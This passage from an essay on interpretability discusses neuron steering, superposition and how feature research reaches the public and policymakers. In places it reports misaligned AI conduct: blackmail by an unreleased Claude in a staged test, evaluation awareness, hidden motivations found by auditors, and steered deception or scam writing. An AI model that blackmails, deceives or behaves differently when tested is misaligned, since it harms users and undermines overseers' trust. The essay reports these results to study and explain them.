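If a neuron writes a readable vector, that vector can also be used for steering. Ordinary steering adds the same vector on every token, whereas a neuron adds its vector only where its gate opens, and by an amount that depends on the text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector".

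They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for a given purpose, based on the neurons' most activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. No step required training or labelled examples. Steering with the chosen neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This fits the earlier comparison of SAE features with probes, where labelled examples also gave an advantage in detecting a known concept.

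The second post also looked at what fine-tuning changes. A fine-tuned model has the same neurons as the original, so researchers can compare them one by one. This is harder with SAEs, which would need retraining or might no longer fit. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that experimenters had hidden in models. Applied to models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous hacking knowledge, it indicated that most of the methods tested hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

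The *Neuron Persona Library* records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when experimenters steered it with each of its 442,368 neurons, pushing the neuron up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9 per cent, the model said that it was someone or something other than an AI. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, for example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus."

These pushes were very large. The experimenters scaled each neuron's output vector to 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream and reduced the strength only if the reply was incoherent. A perpendicular push of that size shrinks the original content to 62 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for clamping a feature at 10 times its maximum. The scaling also removes any information about how strongly the neuron ordinarily fires. The collection therefore shows what 442,368 directions do under heavy steering,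 without comparing them with random directions. It uses only one prompt, and no person has checked the categories, which came from Claude Haiku 5.5. When the experimenters reran 580 of the clear cases in three different ways, 536 gave the same result.

### Do readable neurons refute superposition?

Polysemantic neurons and superposition are separate ideas, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues. Superposition among a layer's neurons would make some of them polysemantic, but a neuron can also have several meanings without superposition, as in the one-neuron example from Bricken and colleagues. Evidence that most neurons are interpretable therefore counts against superposition among the neurons, but it doesn't settle whether there is superposition in the residual stream, where the neurons' outputs add up.

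Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so it needs compression much more. Superposition everywhere would also cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. In addition, a method called VPD, which breaks a model's weights into separately acting components, found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas superposition among the neurons would lead one to expect more. Linsefors presents this view as a current belief about models close to full capacity.

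The sizes of real models support the argument to some extent. Each layer of Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons, and all of them write into a stream of 4,096 dimensions. That makes three output vectors per dimension in each layer and 108 in the whole model, so the vectors can't all be perpendicular. If neurons mostly write distinct, readable concepts, and if their outputs keep the same meaning from layer to layer, as Shone and Dunlap found, then the stream must hold many more concepts than it has dimensions. Many neurons may write nearly the same thing, which would reduce the number of concepts. Even so, readable neurons make superposition in the stream more likely, if anything.

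If every neuron has one consistent meaning, a model could still store more facts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each fact. For example, a set of 20 neurons could distinguish 1,140 facts if each fact used three of them. Shone and Dunlap found that facts depend on many neurons with related meanings, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. Cammarata gives a similar explanation for the InceptionV1 circuit that first suggested superposition, in which a car detector feeds into several dog neurons. If the network were storing the car in that combination of dog neurons, a later neuron would have to recover it, but none does. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

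The recent work weakens the main argument for SAEs on MLP layers, which was that the neurons there are too hard to interpret directly. A researcher who wants to know how an MLP layer contributes to an answer can now reasonably begin with its neurons, since using them requires no extra training and no approximation. SAEs remain more useful in the residual stream, which has no neurons to read because its axes have no special status. At each token, the stream holds the sum of thousands of neurons' outputs and everything the attention layers have moved there, and interpreting that sum still requires an SAE, a probe or a lens.

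## How should these findings be explained to the public and policymakers?

The public and most officials learn about features from demonstrations, company posts and news reports rather than from research papers. The best-known demonstration is Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic put online in May 2024, the same week that Templeton and colleagues published their paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. For 24 hours, anyone on the company's chat website could talk to a copy of the model with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up.

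Anthropic told users that the model would suggest spending ten dollars on driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Willison (2024) calls the demonstration "absurdly fun and weird" and reports that the model's first suggestion for a pet pelican's name was "Golden Gate".

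### What did the demonstration show?

Anthropic wanted people to see what its interpretability research could do. The company wrote that finding and altering features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work. It also explained that it had made "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, rather than asking the model to pretend to be a bridge, adding hidden text to the prompt or fine-tuning the model.

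"Precise" fairly describes the intervention, which changes one known feature by a known amount, but not the effect, because the model brought up the bridge in reply to most questions. The announcement also omitted the strength of the change, which was 10 times the feature's maximum in the paper's own experiment.

Users could not tell steering from prompting, because a hidden instruction to mention the bridge in every reply would have produced similar conversations. The evidence that the feature mattered was in the paper, and the demonstration only illustrated it. Anthropic could have made the demonstration a small experiment by offering two more versions for comparison, one with such an instruction and one steered in a random direction.

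The announcement ended by saying that the same techniques can change the strength of features related to dangerous code, criminal activity or deception. This is true, but a deception feature might change only the topic of the model's responses, as the bridge feature does.

Some of the press coverage was cautious. A photo caption in the New York Times report, reprinted as The Star's *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious* (2024), said that researchers "claim to have found clues". The Times's technology podcast, Hard Fork, used stronger language, calling the experiment "a major breakthrough" in the description of its episode *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024). Josh Batson, one of the paper's authors, explained the experiment as a guest on that episode.

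A feature's effect depends on its strength, so comparing it to a switch is misleading. GZERO Media implied this comparison when it reported that Anthropic could turn features "on or off" and that AI companies might soon have much more control over their models.

### From "feature" to "mind"

The 2024 paper is subtitled *Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*. Anthropic also published a summary for general readers, with a policy memo called *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. The phrase spread, and a United Nations University blog post was about "unveiling the mind" of Claude 3 Sonnet.

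The summary itself was more careful than that title. Anthropic put "thinking" in quotation marks and wrote that it had found only a small subset of the model's concepts. Finding all of them with the same method would take far more computing power than training the model took. Anthropic also noted that a feature for sycophantic praise shows only that Claude could be sycophantic, not that it will be.

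Accounts for general readers left out the measurements, including how many features were dead and how much the reconstructions missed. They also omitted the fact that the researchers had picked their main examples for their straightforward meanings.

The summary also claims too much in one place. Anthropic concluded that the features are probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world and uses those representations, because changing the features changes its behaviour. But clamping features can't by itself show that the model uses them when nobody intervenes.

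The mental vocabulary used to describe the workspace research of July 2026 came from the paper and the company's summary, not from journalists. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* opens by comparing the mind to an ocean and describes a way to shape "what a model thinks", although most of its claims are about representations. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), uses mental language much more freely. For instance, when the J-lens lists a word, the summary describes that word as being on the model's "mind".

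News headlines went a little further, although two of them put the words "thoughts" and "mind" in quotation marks: *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'* (Martindale, 2026) and *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI* (Tahir, 2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss called its podcast episode on the paper "Finding a precondition for consciousness".

| Subject | Paper | Company summary | Coverage |
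|---|---|---|---|
| What the lens finds | "verbalizable representations" | "internal thoughts" | "thoughts" (Martindale) |
| Likeness to people | "an analogous functional distinction" | "reminiscent of our own minds" | "brain-like" (Tahir) |
| Subjective experience | takes no position | not shown by the experiments | "a precondition for consciousness" (Paul, Weiss) |

News coverage conveyed the caveat about experience better than the caveats about the method. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) stated near the top that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels anything. A Russian technology site included the point in its full headline, which said that researchers had found a hidden space for reasoning, though this does not prove that AI is conscious (Darth Sahara (2026), in *Внутри Claude обнаружили скрытое пространство для рассуждений*).

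Anthropic's own summary describes swapping "France" for "China" in the model's activations and getting "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan" in answer to four questions. It omits the failure rate from the paper's wider test, in which most such swaps failed. The summary also describes "deleting the J-space entirely", although the researchers had suppressed only its most active word vectors.

Repeating a disclaimer may not prevent misunderstanding when the rest of the text suggests the opposite. According to Axios, the paper contains the word "conscious" more than 200 times. A month later, Bergmann (2026) observed in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, an article written for IBM, that both admirers and critics had often thought Anthropic was claiming that its models are conscious. The article corrects this mistake, but its subheading promises that the research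 lets us understand when we can trust language models, which is also wrong because a clean J-lens reading doesn't prove that a model is honest.

A picture caption in The Transmitter's article on the emotion research, *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, contains a similar slip. It has "functional feelings" where Sofroniew and colleagues wrote "functional emotions", and the word "feelings" normally implies that somebody feels them.

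Research reports sometimes present a measurement as a model's belief even before the press covers them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the tool indicates that Claude "is aware it is being evaluated" on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark. The researchers had measured how often the tool's descriptions showed signs of such awareness, and the company warns later in the report that these descriptions can be wrong. It would be safer to say that the descriptions suggested awareness of a test on 26 per cent of the benchmark problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of the real conversations examined. The comparison makes it less likely that the describing model produces such descriptions regardless of its input.

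The same post says the tool "succeeded" in an exercise where an auditor had to discover a model's hidden motivation. The auditor found it in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the tool and in less than 3 per cent without it. Policymakers deciding whether to rely on such audits need to know both that the tool raised the success rate at least fourfold and that the auditor still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts with it.

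### What have policymakers been told?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most prominent appeal to governments in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He described a race between understanding AI models and making them more powerful, and hoped researchers could one day give a model something like a brain scan to reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power. His goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He cited Golden Gate Claude as an example of what researchers could already do, and compared steering to zapping a precise part of someone's brain.

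Amodei asked governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, and to control exports of advanced chips, partly to gain time for the research. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on whether interpretability works, but the argument about gaining time depends on how quickly the research progresses. The evidence of progress is mixed, since Anthropic now runs monitors based on activations, but not as a primary defence.

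Official documents have mostly treated interpretability as unfinished research. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, told governments that developers still understood little about how their general-purpose models work. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) called the inner workings of the most advanced systems "poorly understood" and recommended an interpretability research programme led by DARPA, the defence research agency.

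The European Union's AI Act uses "explanation" in another sense. Under Article 86, people affected by certain decisions made with high-risk AI systems can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. Someone refused a loan would want to know whether the system considered their income or their address, and how much its output counted in the decision. They couldn't learn this from a list of active features unless someone had shown that those features affected the result. An official who hears that researchers can "explain" a model should ask which kind of explanation they mean.

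Researchers have explained this work to lawyers too. Batson was also the guest on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, where the host introduced Anthropic's work as important for sensitive uses of AI such as hiring. Batson suggested that judges should have to write rulings at least as reasonable as those an AI system produces. This standard applies to the written ruling, but the reasons an AI system writes may not be the ones that produced its decision. Interpretability researchers try to find out whether they are.

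Careful wording matters more when a model has already done harm. Lindsey sees a growing need for "legible public communication" about the causes of such incidents. Investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Using that word loosely in a blog post may do little damage, but in an incident report it could determine whether readers blame the model, the person who wrote its instructions or the company that trained it.

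### Who benefits from the announcements?

Most results in this field come from companies that sell the models under study or tools for examining them. In its 2024 summary, for example, Anthropic also wrote that Claude had "a best-in-industry safety profile" and invited readers to apply for jobs. In the 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that have to explain their decisions.

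Goodfire, which published the case for readable neurons, has an interest in readers believing that networks are easier to understand than experts had thought, because that makes its tools look more valuable. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

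None of this makes the results false, and these companies have also published unflattering results. Only five months after Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic reported that feature steering might not be reliable enough for targeted changes. It also invited outside commentary on the workspace paper, which resembled peer review except that Anthropic chose the reviewers. One was Neel Nanda, who works for a competitor and repeated some of the experiments on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, also contributed commentary with colleagues. They explain that Anthropic's paper was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

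### How do audiences respond to such explanations?

Psychologists have studied a similar problem with brain research. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short accounts of psychological findings, each with a good or a circular explanation. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain areas without adding to the logic. People without expertise found the explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, and the effect was stronger for the circular ones. Students taking a neuroscience course were also susceptible, but experts were not.

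Adding a brain image to a news article has little or no effect on how convincing its reasoning seems, according to *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013). The paper combined ten replications, involving nearly 2,000 people, with the original data from *Seeing is Believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008), which had found that the image made the reasoning seem more convincing. The persuasive effect of irrelevant neuroscience in words has held up better. In *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found it in other sciences too: people preferred explanations that mentioned a more basic level, such as chemistry in an explanation about biology, even when this information was irrelevant.

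Features belong to a more basic level of this kind. If a sycophancy feature merely responds to flattery in the text, then saying "The model flattered the user because its sycophancy feature was active" only repeats that there was flattery. The psychology experiments suggest that many people would still find this a more satisfying explanation because it mentions a feature, though the experiments did not test claims about AI. A direct test would give people the same account of a chatbot's mistake with and without an irrelevant mention of a feature.

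Experiments on AI explanations give another reason for caution, because they suggest that more insight into a model does not always lead to better-placed trust. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that people answering questions with an AI system's help were more likely to accept its recommendation when it came with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation was correct. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate flat prices using a simple statistical model. Those who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information. Both teams studied people using an AI system's advice, not people reading about research.

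### One finding in four wordings

Suppose researchers find a feature in a chatbot that is active on stories about liars. They could describe it in four ways, each requiring different evidence.

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "This feature responds to text about deception." | Tests on new texts, including near misses such as jokes and honest mistakes, with figures for both specificity and sensitivity |
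| "This feature can drive the model to deceive." | Steering that makes the model mislead its user, not just write about lies, at a stated strength and compared with other directions of the same length |
| "The model ordinarily uses this feature when it deceives." | Cases in which the unsteered model deceives, and in which suppressing the feature at ordinary strengths makes it more honest while a matched control does not |
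| "This model is deceptive." | The rate at which the unsteered model misleads people in realistic use, when it has the correct information |

Anthropic's 2024 research supports the claim that a related feature can drive a model's behavior. When a user claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses", Sonnet normally corrected this, but it gave a fawning and untruthful reply when researchers set the feature for sycophantic praise to a high value. The closest evidence that a model ordinarily uses a feature comes from an experiment in which suppressing words such as "honestly" undid most of the effect of honesty training on Haiku 4.5's progress reports. That experiment covered only words related to honesty in one set of tests.

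Finding a feature for deception does not establish that a model is deceptive, because that is a claim about its conduct. Steering may also bring out behaviour that the model otherwise avoids. For instance, Sonnet normally refused to write a scam email, but it wrote one when researchers strongly activated a feature for such emails. A headline such as "Claude writes scams" would have presented the result of that intervention as the model's normal behaviour.

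The shift from saying that a feature can drive a behavior to saying that the model ordinarily uses the feature to produce it is the easiest to miss, since both are claims about causes. Anthropic made this shift in its own 2024 summary. Including the experimental condition helps, because "when researchers raised this feature to five times its usual maximum, the model began to deceive" is harder to misunderstand than "this feature makes the model deceive".

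### Are vivid demonstrations and metaphors of mind worth the risk?

Unlike a written summary, Golden Gate Claude let anyone ask questions the researchers had not chosen. The subject was harmless and the effect was obvious. Users could also see a side effect, because the model kept bringing up the bridge where it wasn't relevant. After trying it, Willison correctly described the method in one sentence, as boosting a feature while the model runs. People who have watched a model change like this understand that its output depends on internal quantities that researchers can partly identify and alter.

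The demonstration is a poor guide to how well steering usually works. Visitors saw one of millions of features, at a strength chosen for its striking effect. They could easily have concluded that researchers can adjust any concept this way, including honesty. The AxBench results and Anthropic's study of social bias are both evidence against that conclusion. Including a feature that didn't steer the model as intended would have made the demonstration much more informative and nearly as entertaining.

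Critics often underestimate the case for using metaphors of mind. In the public summary of the emotion research, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that attributing human emotions to models can lead to misplaced trust or over-attachment, but they argue that refusing all such language also has drawbacks. "Desperate" refers to a pattern they can measure, with effects much like those expected of a desperate person, and someone who had ruled out the word from the start might not have looked for that pattern.

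Critics reply that this vocabulary makes a product sound like a person. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, models follow statistical patterns in language and don't make morally informed choices, and the AI industry relies on myth-making. The criticism is fair when a company writes that a model "decided" something in a staged scenario. But statistical patterns alone don't fully explain a model's behavior, because they have to work through some internal calculation, as the swap of "spider" for "ant" showed. Researchers can describe that calculation without claiming that the model has thoughts.

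A metaphor is useful if it leads people to correct predictions, and "desperate" only partly does. It correctly suggests that pressure could lead to cheating. But it also suggests a lasting mood that belongs to someone, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a persistent emotional state in the model's activations. People relying on human psychology would also probably not predict that "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail.

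The phrase "reading Claude's thoughts" is misleading because it suggests a complete transcript, when researchers get a list of single words. Anthropic reports that the J-space holds a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. "Researchers can detect some of the concepts a model is using but has not written down" is longer but avoids that impression.

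Metaphors that don't involve minds can also be helpful. Scientific American compared developers to gardeners, who choose the seeds and prune the plants but don't design each stem. The comparison explains why a company may not understand its own model, without implying that the model has feelings. In the same article, Lindsey said that everything in "the model's head" was messy and entangled, which suggests that researchers find metaphors about minds hard to avoid.

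### What should a responsible summary include?

A short summary can't reproduce a paper's methods, but it should state these facts about any steering result:

- **Selection:** how many features or examples the researchers looked at, why they chose this one, and how often the same test failed.
- **Strength:** how large the change was compared with the feature's normal range or the typical size of the activations.
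- **Controls:** what happened with other directions of the same size, and with a simple prompt if the claim is about practical control.
- **Side effects:** what else changed, including the quality of the text.
- **Model and date:** the exact version, whether the public can use it, and when the researchers tested it.

All of this can fit into a paragraph that a newspaper could print. For the blackmail experiment, it might read:

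"In April 2026, Anthropic researchers reported on a pattern linked to desperation inside an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they strengthened it by one twentieth of the typical size of the model's internal activity, the rate of blackmail in one staged test rose from 22 to 72 per cent. They chose this pattern from among 171 because of how it behaved in that test. Strengthening a pattern for calm by the same amount stopped the blackmail, but in other tests, strengthening the calm pattern made the model more likely to flatter users. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail in such tests. The result does not show that the model feels desperate."
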